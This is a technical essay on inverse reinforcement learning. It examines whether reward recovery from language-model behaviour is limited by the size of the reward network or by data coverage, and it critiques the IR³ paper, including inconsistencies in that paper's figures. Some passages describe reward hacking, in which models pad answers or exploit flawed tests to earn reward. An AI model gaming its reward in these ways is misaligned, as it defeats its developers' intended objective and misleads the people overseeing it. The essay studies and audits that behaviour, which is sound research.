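# Whether Network Size or Data Coverage Limits Reward Recovery in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

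## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward that the agent acts to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Before the inverse problem had its current name, Kalman asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered from an optimal controller, and economists in the 1970s tried to infer utility functions from observed choices, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent is now often a language model. Developers train these models against reward models whose workings are hard to inspect, and want to know what objective the finished model learned.

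Researchers usually represent the inferred reward with a neural network, called the reward network, and must choose its size. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *IR³* that the match between inferred and true reward improved as the network grew to about 100 million parameters, then levelled off. They suggested that the limit was then the information in the behaviour rather than the size of the network. Whether that follows depends on what counts as a match and how many different things can prevent one.

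### The problem forwards and backwards

Suppose a driver goes to work each morning by a motorway or a lane. Her state is where she is at any moment, and her action is the road she picks. Her policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics describe which state follows each action. The motorway gives her a reward of 0 while she drives and 10 when she arrives, because she arrives early, and the lane gives her 4 while she drives and 4 when she arrives. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step she has to wait for it.

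With γ = 0.9, the motorway totals 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the lane 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6, so the best policy takes the motorway. With γ = 0.3, the lane is better, by 5.2 to 3. The lane is also better with γ = 0.9, by 7.6 to 7.2, if the motorway jams one morning in five and a late arrival is worth nothing. Her tastes are the same in all three cases, but behaviour depends on reward, dynamics and discount together, so an observer who has the dynamics or the discount wrong will probably get the reward wrong too.

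Cao and colleagues define the inverse problem as finding the reward given full knowledge of the policy, the dynamics and the discount, plus an assumption about how the agent optimises. They treat estimating the policy as a separate, simpler problem that can be solved by counting how often the agent takes each action in a state. The fraction of visits on which it takes a given action converges to the true probability, provided the agent keeps returning to that state.

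If the driver is a perfect optimiser, it is almost impossible to recover the exact reward from behaviour, because many rewards explain the same choices. If the driver takes the motorway every day, any arrival reward above about 8.4 explains it, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) called exact recovery "ill-posed" for this reason.

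### An expert who is usually right

Their way forward was to model the expert as noisy. They assumed that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, and they looked for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature counts equal those in the demonstrations. Many distributions pass that test. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts require, and for deterministic dynamics it has a simple form:

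P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Here Z, the partition function, is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's odds by e, about 2.7.

Under this model, how often the driver takes the worse path reveals the difference in reward between the two. If we treat her totals of 9 and 7.6 as the rewards of the two paths, the odds that she takes the motorway are exp(1.4), or about 4 to 1, so she takes it on roughly four mornings in five. An observer who counts those mornings can recover the gap of 1.4 by taking the logarithm of the odds. The observer can't recover the totals themselves, because 109 and 107.6 would produce the same odds.

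The recovered reward depends on where the observer assumes the noise enters. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their path model gives each route a probability of one third. A model with noisy choices at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. An observer who applied the path model to a driver who chose junction by junction would wrongly conclude that the separate route was better by log 2, or about 0.7, and more data would make the observer more confident in this error.

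### The log-ratio identity for language models

Text generation fits the same frame. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the state as the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics as appending that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown. For the derivation below, we can treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action.

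Developers commonly train the model for reward while charging it for drifting away from where it started. Write π_0 for the baseline policy, the model before this training, and π for the policy in training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

(average of R(x, y) under π) − β × KL(π, π_0)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_0. The best policy then follows in four steps.

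1. Put both averages into one sum over responses: Σ π(y|x) × [R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_0(y|x))].
2. Since R equals β log exp(R/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm: −β Σ π(y|x) × log[π(y|x) / (π_0(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β))].
3. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z(x) be its actual sum over all responses, and define q(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The objective becomes −β KL(π, q) + β log Z(x).
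4. The policy does not appear in the final term, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy, the expert policy π_E, is q.

Taking logarithms of q and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log(π_E(y|x) / π_0(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is β times the log of how much more likely training made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is a prompt offset: one can add any such quantity to the reward without changing a single comparison between responses to the same prompt. (Beigi and colleagues begin from the same exponential form but drop the β when they rearrange it. This changes the units of the reward and leaves every ranking alone.)

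Some invented numbers help. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the ground-truth rewards are 2 and 4, and β = 2.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | 2 | 4 |
| Baseline probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Expert probability | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| β × log ratio | −0.59 | 1.41 |
| After adding β log Z = 2.59 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The expert still produces A more often than B, although B has twice the reward, so anyone who looked at the expert alone would get the order backwards. The evidence is in the change from the baseline. This is why methods of this kind work from behavioural contrasts, which are sets of behaviours in the same situation whose difference bears on the reward. The log ratios give the reward gap of 2 only if the observer knows β. If the observer wrongly sets β to 1, the gap has the right sign but comes out as 1, half its true size. The observer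 also cannot get the 2.59 from behaviour on this prompt, because that number depends on the rewards the observer is trying to recover.

The identity holds exactly only for a policy that reached the optimum. In practice, training stops short of it, so the ratio measures how training changed the model, which can differ from the change the reward would produce at the optimum.

### Imitation, prediction and a reward that travels

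Some people try to recover a reward because they want to copy the expert, but copying doesn't require one. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's recorded actions.

Others want to predict what the expert will do next, and a reward can help with that even if it is not the true one. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using 22 road and turn features and over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The model predicted routes well, but the study could not test whether it had recovered the drivers' real reward, because nobody knew what that reward was. The theory does not require recovery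 either, because a learner that matches the expert's feature counts does as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, provided that reward is linear in those features.

The most demanding aim is to recover a reward that remains correct when the situation changes. Cao and colleagues motivate this aim with the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy forecasting: a pattern fitted to behaviour under the old rules may fail once the rules change, because people re-optimise. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If A is removed, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

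Beigi and colleagues ask for something in between, a reward that faithfully explains the shift from baseline to expert and supports interventions on particular features, but need not be the exact reward used in training. They still grade the result against the true reward, and a claim about what limits recovery has to depend on such comparisons.

### Measuring the match

Measuring how well a method recovers a reward requires knowing the true one. In a controlled experiment, researchers therefore choose a ground-truth reward, train the expert on it, hide it from the recovery method, and compare the two rewards afterwards. Reconstruction fidelity is how close the recovered reward is to the ground truth under a stated measure, and the choice of measure matters more than one might expect.

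Pearson correlation measures how nearly the recovered rewards lie on a rising straight line against the true ones. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values, so any rising curve scores perfectly. Neither cares about overall scale or a constant shift. Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that both rewards put in the same order. These can disagree wildly. Take two prompts with two responses each, and two candidate rewards, again invented:

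| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs within a prompt ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 2, 4 | 12, 14 | | | |
| Candidate I | −0.6, 1.4 | −0.6, 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2 of 2 |
| Candidate II | 4, 2 | 14, 12 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0 of 2 |

Candidate I is the log-ratio reward without its prompt offsets. It contains everything the behaviour could have revealed, but its correlation over the pooled responses is very poor. Candidate II has the correct offsets but gets every choice wrong, so a policy trained on it would move in the wrong direction on both prompts. A correlation pooled over prompts therefore mixes the part of the reward that drives behaviour with a part that behaviour cannot reveal.

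Pairwise accuracy within a prompt avoids that problem but has others. It counts misordering two nearly equal responses the same as misordering an excellent response and a terrible one, and it depends on how hard the sampled pairs are. A reward with 90% accuracy may make scattered errors or fail every time on one kind of response. Beigi and colleagues also measure the overlap between the tenth of responses that each reward scores highest, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward will end up producing high-scoring responses. But the overlap covers only sampled responses, and hard optimisation can find others.

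Another approach strips out the irrelevant differences before comparing. Gleave and colleagues built the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for rewards over steps in an environment, where the main irrelevant difference is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path the additions cancel one another until only −Φ of the starting state is left in the long run, and no policy can change where it starts. EPIC first replaces each reward with a canonical version from which shaping has vanished:

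C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Pearson correlation of the two canonical rewards over a chosen coverage distribution of steps. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scale, shift and shaping, none of which changes the best policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) treats this invariance as crucial for comparing rewards directly. When a whole response is one action, shaping reduces to a single number per prompt, the prompt offset, and the analogous correction is to subtract each prompt's mean reward before correlating. With this correction, Candidate I in the table above has a correlation of 1 and Candidate II has a correlation of −1.

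A policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most 16K‖R‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ times the EPIC distance between that reward and the true one, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K is large if the optimal policies visit steps to which the coverage distribution gives little probability. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, a correlation of 0.9 (a distance of 0.22) allows a loss of about 36‖R‖, while a policy that received ‖R‖ at every step would collect only 10‖R‖ in total.

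EPIC's canonical step averages over combinations of states and actions drawn independently, some of which never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values can be inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues think including impossible steps is useful, because a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Which side is right depends on whether the reward will be used in new environments. *STARC* (2023), which presents a general framework for distances between rewards, also proves that no EPIC-like metric is sound, meaning roughly that a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. For example, suppose every action triggers a fair coin flip, and the same enormous bet on that flip is added to both a reward and its exact negative.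 The shared bet dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance is small, but the bet averages to zero whatever the agent does, so the two best policies remain opposites. The guarantee of Gleave and colleagues still holds because the bet also inflates ‖R‖. This failure does not arise in text generation, where appending a token involves no chance.

Finally, one can train a fresh policy on the recovered reward and see whether it behaves like the expert. Beigi and colleagues also do this, reasoning that a reward can match on average and still differ in the regions that most influence training. Gleave and colleagues point out that a correct reward fails this test if the training algorithm does a poor job, and that a wrong reward passes if its errors lie where the new policy never goes, as with the agent that always reached A. A pass also applies only to the prompts and the penalty on drift used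 in the test.

### Four sources of error

A recovered reward may fall short on a measure that suits the purpose because the network cannot represent the true reward. For example, if taxi drivers avoid left turns only at rush hour, a weighted sum of road and turn features that omit the time of day cannot express that preference, regardless of the weights or the number of recorded trips. Fixing this requires a more expressive network or better inputs.

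A second possibility is that the sample is finite. In the two-response example, the expert gives A with probability 0.595. In a sample of ten responses, exactly eight will be A about one time in nine. That matches the baseline's 0.80, so the estimated reward gap is zero when the true gap is 2. More responses of the same kind reduce this sampling error. Extra features need not make it much worse, at least for linear rewards, since Ziebart and colleagues note that the error bound on the feature averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

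Training may instead stop before the optimiser finds a better reward that the network can represent and the data support. Longer or better-tuned training helps in this case. If the training schedule stays the same, a larger network may even end up further from its best fit than a small network does from its own.

The remaining source of error is that the data do not determine a unique reward. They leave open the prompt offset, for example, and the reward of any response that neither the baseline nor the expert ever produces, for which the log ratio is zero over zero. Unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a set of rewards that fit equally well, called the feasible reward set. Only a different kind of data or an added assumption can narrow this set. Cao and colleagues isolate this error by assuming the policy is known exactly, which removes the sampling problem.

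Adding parameters directly affects only the first of these errors. If fidelity stops rising as the network grows, that is consistent with the network being large enough, but the plateau does not show which of the other errors remains. Beigi and colleagues call the new limit "information content", which covers both a sample that is too small and data that could never determine the reward. Collecting another 50,000 pairs from the same two models would reduce the sampling error but not the ambiguity.

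## What did the experiment that found the plateau measure?

Beigi and colleagues were studying reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, for example by padding its answers because the reward model favours length. Their framework, IR³ (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification), reconstructs the reward that a trained model seems to have learned, breaks that reward into readable features, and retrains the model without the features that look like hacks. They found the plateau in the reconstruction stage, which they call contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, while choosing a default size for the reward network. They explained it in a single hedged sentence, and the experiment was not designed to separate a limit in the network from a limit in the data.

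### Picking out the expert's response

For each prompt, the method samples one response from the expert policy and K responses from the baseline policy. The reward network gives each of the K + 1 responses a score r, and its task is to pick out the expert's. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(response i is the expert's) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_0) + exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_K)]

The loss, InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the expert response, averaged over prompts. A network that scores all responses equally has a loss of log(K + 1), or about 1.6 when K is 4. Each training step pushes the expert response's score up and the baseline responses' scores down. The push on each baseline response is proportional to the probability that the network currently assigns to that response being the expert's.

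The argument that a guessing game like this should recover a reward uses the exponential form of the expert policy derived earlier, where r stands for R/β.

1. Suppose response i is the expert's. The chance of drawing this particular set is then π_E(y_i|x) times the baseline probability π_0 of every other response.
2. The expert's probability is π_0(y_i|x) exp(r_i) / Z(x). Substituting it supplies the one baseline probability that was missing, so the chance becomes exp(r_i) / Z(x) times the product of the baseline probabilities of all K + 1 responses.
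3. That product and Z(x) are the same whichever response is the expert's. They cancel when we divide by the sum over all the candidates, and only the softmax is left.

The auditor therefore needs only samples of text from the two models, not their probabilities. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists IR³ among methods for auditing a finished model and says the reconstruction uses only black-box output.

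The earlier two-response prompt illustrates the cancellation. The baseline produces A and B with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, and the expert produces them with probabilities 0.595 and 0.405. If K = 1 and the set contains one A and one B, the probability that the expert wrote B is (0.405 × 0.80) / (0.405 × 0.80 + 0.595 × 0.20), or 0.73. A softmax gives B this probability when B's score is 1 higher than A's, which equals the true reward gap of 2 divided by β = 2.

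Adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the softmax unchanged, so the loss cannot determine the prompt offset. Beigi and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity, provided the probabilities are known for every possible set of responses. Real data fall far short of this because a long response hardly ever occurs twice, so the network has to learn from features that many responses share. If 30% of the expert's responses and 10% of the baseline's open with an apology, and the responses are otherwise alike, the network should score a response that opens with an apology higher than one that doesn't by log(0.30/0.10) − log(0.70/0.90), or about 1.35. If neither model ever writes a poem, the network's score for one depends on how it happens to generalise.

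### Recovering five known rewards

The baseline was a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Beigi and colleagues used each of five existing reward models in turn as the ground-truth reward. For each one, they compared the expert with the baseline, trained a reward network of 98 million parameters on 50,000 contrastive pairs with K = 4, and evaluated its scores against the known reward. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

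They also trained a new policy from the baseline on each recovered reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the settings that had produced the expert. The last two columns below describe these policies. The reward gap is how much less ground-truth reward the new policy earns than the expert. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's responses to the expert's, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

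| Ground-truth reward | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy | Overlap in top tenth | Reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The retrained policies behave much like the experts, and their scores on two capability benchmarks (MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics) stay within about half a point of the experts' scores. The five rewards rank in the same order on every measure, so the differences in Spearman correlation are probably real. These differences also matter for behaviour, since from UltraRM to ArmoRM the correlation falls by 0.08 and the reward gap more than quadruples.

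The network size, the number of pairs and K were the same for all five rewards, so something else made ArmoRM harder to recover. Its form may be the reason. The survey groups ArmoRM with methods that learn several separate reward components and then combine them, and such a reward could need a more expressive network. It's also possible that training on ArmoRM changed the model's behaviour in ways that revealed less about the reward. Running the larger network on ArmoRM would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the published size test has only one series of results, probably for a different reward. In the tests that varied K and the number of pairs, the default setting has a Spearman correlation of 0.89, an accuracy of 87.8% and a KL divergence of 0.021, all identical to the figures for UltraRM in the main results. If the size test also used UltraRM, then Beigi and colleagues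 observed the plateau on the reward that was easiest to recover.

### Did the network use everything in the pairs?

Beigi and colleagues also asked whether simpler methods could reproduce the expert. Imitation learning fine-tunes the baseline on the expert's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward network. In this experiment, the expert's responses were treated as preferred and the baseline's as rejected.

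| Policy | KL divergence from expert | Ground-truth reward | Win rate against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Contrastive inverse reinforcement learning | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Retraining on the recovered reward captures 94% of the expert's gain over the baseline, while DPO captures 99%. Beigi and colleagues expected DPO to do slightly better because it optimises the policy directly. They prefer the explicit reward because they can break it into parts and edit it, which DPO does not allow.

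The comparison also bears on what limits recovery, though the paper doesn't use it that way. If DPO learned from the same pairs, those pairs contained enough information to get closer to the expert than the 98-million-parameter reward network and PPO did together, so a lack of information in the pairs didn't stop the retrained policy at 94%. The loss could have occurred in the reward network, which is far smaller than the seven-billion-parameter policy that DPO adjusts, or in the PPO step, which DPO skips. I lean towards PPO, since a larger reward network barely improved the retrained policy, but the table isn't enough to tell which it was.

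The later stages of IR³ rely on the same network. Beigi and colleagues detected hacked responses using the part of the recovered reward that they attributed to hacks. It scored a hacked response above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the reward the model had been hacking. In a synthetic test, penalising the features in that part during retraining cut the gap between the flawed reward and the true one from 1.86 to 0.41. A recovered reward can evidently be useful well before it is perfect, but these tests used only one network size, so we can't tell from them whether usefulness levels off at the same point as the correlation.

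### Changing one setting at a time

Beigi and colleagues started from a default of 98 million parameters, 50,000 pairs and K = 4, and varied each setting separately. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

| Setting varied | Value | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 24M (2 layers, width 512) | 0.78 | not given |
| | 46M (4 layers, width 1,024) | 0.85 | not given |
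| | **98M (8 layers, width 2,048)** | 0.89 | not given |
| | 210M (12 layers, width 4,096) | 0.89 | not given |
| Number of pairs | 5,000 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 80.2% |
| | 10,000 | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 84.1% |
| | 25,000 | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 86.5% |
| | **50,000** | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 87.8% |
| | 100,000 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 88.1% |
| Baseline responses per prompt (K) | 1 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 85.2% |
| | 2 | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 86.1% |
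| | **4** | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 87.8% |
| | 8 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 87.9% |
| | 16 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 88.2% |

The experiment also varied the backbone, the pretrained language model that turns each response into input features for the reward network. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both gave 0.89, and Mistral-7B gave 0.88.

They inferred from the size results that once the network is expressive enough, reward recovery is limited by the "information content and coverage of the behavioral contrasts". The first half of that inference is reasonable. Increasing the network from 98 to 210 million parameters brought no visible gain, so expressiveness probably wasn't limiting recovery of this reward from these pairs.

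The second half is hard to reconcile with the rows on the number of pairs. Doubling the pairs from 50,000 to 100,000 helped no more than doubling the network did. If the flat line for size shows that size is not the limit, the same reasoning should rule out the number of pairs. Beigi and colleagues draw that conclusion when they discuss dataset size, writing that about 50,000 pairs provide sufficient coverage of the shift between the two policies. A few lines later, they attribute the plateau in size to coverage.

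The two statements are compatible if "coverage" means something different in each. Every additional pair came from the same two policies, which reduces sampling error but rarely shows either policy doing anything new. So 50,000 pairs could be enough to measure this shift in behaviour, while the shift itself could reveal only part of the reward. This hypothesis may well be right, but the experiment didn't test it, because it varied only the number of contrasts. A test would need different kinds of contrast, such as responses from a third policy or responses to prompts chosen to separate two features that usually occur together.

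Raising K from 4 to 16 quadruples the number of baseline responses per prompt, but it doesn't fill this gap, because each prompt still has one expert response and the responses still come from the same two policies. The correlation rose by 0.01, which is within the error bars.

### The combination nobody ran

Varying one setting at a time can also miss a limit that depends on two settings together. The published results fill three of the four cells below.

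| | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 98M parameters | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 210M parameters | 0.89 | not run |

A larger network may need more data to benefit from its extra flexibility, because with too few pairs it fits noise in the sample. Additional data may also contain finer patterns that only the larger network can represent. In that case, recovery would improve only if both network size and data increased. A value of 0.92 in the empty cell would mean that size and data had jointly limited recovery. A value of 0.89 would make a shared cause more likely, such as a feature of the measurement that affects every run.

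The shape of the curves weakly suggests that the two plateaus share a cause. As the network grew, the shortfall from a perfect correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.15 to 0.11. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, the largest network would have reached a correlation of about 0.92. Extending the trend for the number of pairs gives about 0.91. Instead, both curves abruptly stop rising at 0.89. Two unrelated limits could produce this by coincidence, particularly since Beigi and colleagues rounded to two decimal places, but a common ceiling would produce it naturally.

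The prompt offset is one possible limit on the correlations. Beigi and colleagues don't specify whether they calculated the correlations within each prompt or over responses pooled from many prompts. If they pooled the responses, some of the missing 0.11 could come from prompt offsets that no network could have learned from these pairs.

### What "network size" meant here

Width and depth increased together at every step across the four networks, so the results can't show which of them produced the early gains. The hidden layers also grew much faster than the parameter counts suggest. In a standard network, the number of weights connecting one hidden layer to the next grows with the square of the width, so doubling both width and depth multiplies the total number of these weights by about eight. The reported parameter counts only double, so many of the smaller networks' parameters are probably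 outside these connections, for example in an input layer.

This makes the last step stronger evidence, because the hidden layers grew about sixfold between 98 million and 210 million parameters and the correlation didn't change. It also makes the "100 million" in the main finding hard to apply to another architecture.

The network size rows are the only ones in the table above without error bars. This hardly matters for the early gains, because a rise from 0.78 to 0.85 is far larger than the spread between seeds in the other rows. It matters more for the plateau, which depends on a comparison between two rounded numbers. If the size rows have intervals like those in the other rows, the experiment could easily have missed a true improvement of 0.01.

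The size test also didn't change the backbone, a model with billions of parameters that computes the reward network's input features. If those features omit something the true reward depends on, a larger reward network can't restore it. The backbone comparison offers some reassurance because three different models gave nearly the same result, but all three could share the same omission.

### Errors in the published figures

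Several numbers in the paper contradict one another. The most frequent problem is the KL divergence between the retrained policy and the expert, which differs by a factor of ten from place to place:

| Test | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, 98M and 210M | 0.021 and 0.020 | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| Number of pairs, 5,000 and 50,000 | 0.58 and 0.21 | 0.058 and 0.021 |
| Backbones, lowest and highest | 0.20 and 0.23 | 0.020 and 0.023 |

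The table for the number of pairs also contains an error. Its entry for 25,000 pairs is 0.26, but the entries on either side are 0.038 and 0.021, so the intended value is almost certainly 0.026.

The main results report KL divergence on the smaller scale, which can't be right if the figures are for whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of D differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any event. The baseline's divergence from the expert is 0.0458, which allows a difference of 0.15. The baseline should therefore win at least 35% of comparisons with the expert, but it won only 18.2%. Either the figures are averages per token, which would be a common choice, or the larger scale is correct.

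If all the figures do share a scale, they contain a surprise about weak rewards. The policy retrained with the 24-million-parameter network ends up at 0.052 from the expert, and the one retrained with 5,000 pairs at 0.058. Both are further away than the baseline was before any retraining. A Spearman correlation of 0.78 sounds respectable, yet on this measure a policy trained on such a reward moves away from the behaviour it was supposed to reproduce. (It could still earn more ground-truth reward than the baseline, and the paper doesn't report that figure for these runs.)

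Other discrepancies are smaller:

- The abstract gives a correlation of 0.89 with the ground-truth rewards across several configurations. The Spearman correlations in the main table run from 0.81 to 0.89 and average 0.86. The Pearson correlations do average 0.89.
- Beigi and colleagues write that the variance of the gradient falls steadily as K grows, but their table has it rising from 1.0 to 3.1 times its starting value. The column may be meant as the factor of reduction.
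- They put the accuracy gain from K = 4 to K = 16 at 2.4%. The table has 87.8% and 88.2%, a gain of 0.4 points.
- They state that retraining recovers 96% to 99% of the expert's gain in reward, whereas the comparison with DPO implies 94%.
- The average accuracy in the main table is 85.8%, but its five rows average 86.1%.

None of these errors directly affects the plateau result. The Spearman figures for network size and for the number of pairs are the same in the text and the tables, and a uniform factor-of-ten error in the KL values would not change the direction of any trend. But this many errors in a handful of tables is a reason not to rely on differences of a point or two, and the only evidence for a plateau is the absence of such a difference.

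An independent rerun would help, but there doesn't seem to be one yet. The April 2026 survey describes IR³ without testing it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) moved on to studying what a coding model learns about a flawed set of tests before it begins to exploit them. They trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had both the flawed and intended rewards, a setup well suited to testing reward recovery at several scales. However, they studied the models' reasoning, answers to direct questions and internal activations instead.

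## When is the reward network too small?

A reward network is too small when no setting of its weights reproduces the true reward. The approximation error is the gap between the true reward and the closest reward the network can represent. This error probably explains why the correlation that Beigi and colleagues measured rose from 0.78 to 0.89 as the number of parameters increased from 24 million to 98 million. How much the error matters depends on the reward, the data and the measure, as an example with a two-feature reward shows.

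### A reward for two things at once

Suppose the reward is log 5, or about 1.61, when a response is correct and cites a source, and 0 otherwise. Let x₁ be 1 if the response is correct and x₂ be 1 if it cites a source, with each 0 otherwise. If the baseline produces the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ equally often and β is 1, the expert produces correct responses that cite a source five times as often as each of the other combinations.

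An observer fits a linear reward, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Under the maximum-entropy model, the best fit reproduces the expert's average feature counts. The expert answers correctly 5/8 + 1/8 = 3/4 of the time and cites a source equally often. Since exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) splits into one factor per feature, the features are independent under the fitted model, and each has odds of 3 to 1. Both weights are therefore log 3, or about 1.10.

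| Response | True reward | Linear reward | Expert's probability | Probability under the linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Correct answer only | 0 | 1.10 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Source only | 0 | 1.10 | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| Both | 1.61 | 2.20 | 0.625 | 0.563 |

The observer used exact probabilities, so these errors would remain even with unlimited data. The correlation between the linear and true rewards is 0.82, and more demonstrations would only bring the estimated weights closer to 1.10. Pairwise accuracy is still perfect, because the linear reward ranks the full combination above the other three, which are tied under the true reward. But a policy trained on the linear reward produces half-finished responses 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the expert.

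A single hidden unit removes the error, since 1.61 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is zero unless both features are present. Adding the product x₁x₂ to the linear reward as a third input works just as well. If a reward depends on many such combinations, a small network has to use its few units for the combinations that matter most, so we should expect each increase in size to bring a smaller gain.

A reward model that is too simple can also fail completely. Suppose an expert always either answers a question or asks for clarification, and never does both or neither. A linear reward with one weight for answering and one for asking must make both choices optimal. If either weight were negative, doing neither would be better than the action with that weight. If either were positive, doing both would be better than taking the other action alone. Both weights must therefore be zero. *How does Inverse RL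 Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If, at every stage of the task, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions it avoids, then the only linear reward that makes the expert optimal is zero everywhere. The feasible reward set then contains only this useless reward, so a unique answer can be a sign that the reward model is too simple.

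Narrow data can hide the fact that a reward network is too small. If every response in the first example had both features or neither, a linear reward would fit perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1.61, and testing it on similar responses would reveal no error. It would fail only on responses with one feature. So when fidelity stops rising with network size, the network is large enough for the differences in those data, but more varied behaviour might still need a larger one.

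### From weighted sums to neural networks

Early methods mostly used linear rewards, so researchers had to supply any combination of features that mattered. *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Burdick, 2017) lists the main alternatives. In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun represented the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a state's reward from the rewards of states with similar features, so the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner used a multi-layer neural network in 2015.

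The maximum-entropy method needed little change to accommodate a network. Its gradient is a sum over states and actions:

Σ (expert's visits − model's visits) × (gradient of the reward with respect to its weights)

For a linear reward, the last factor is the feature vector, and the sum is the mismatch in feature counts that Ziebart and colleagues set to zero. For a neural network, backpropagation computes that factor. The step that takes the most computation, predicting which states the model would visit under the current reward, is the same in both cases.

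Li and Burdick tested how network size affects the recovery of a known reward. They built a four-dimensional grid with ten positions per dimension, or 10,000 states, and scattered objects in it that emit positive or negative reward. Each object's reward decays exponentially with distance, and a state's true reward is the sum over objects. The network received only the distances to the objects. Li and Burdick generated 200,000 trajectories of length 10 from the true reward, trained networks of different widths and of three to eight layers (counting input and output) on them, and correlated the recovered reward with the true one. The correlation rose as the networks grew, and extra width helped more than extra depth.

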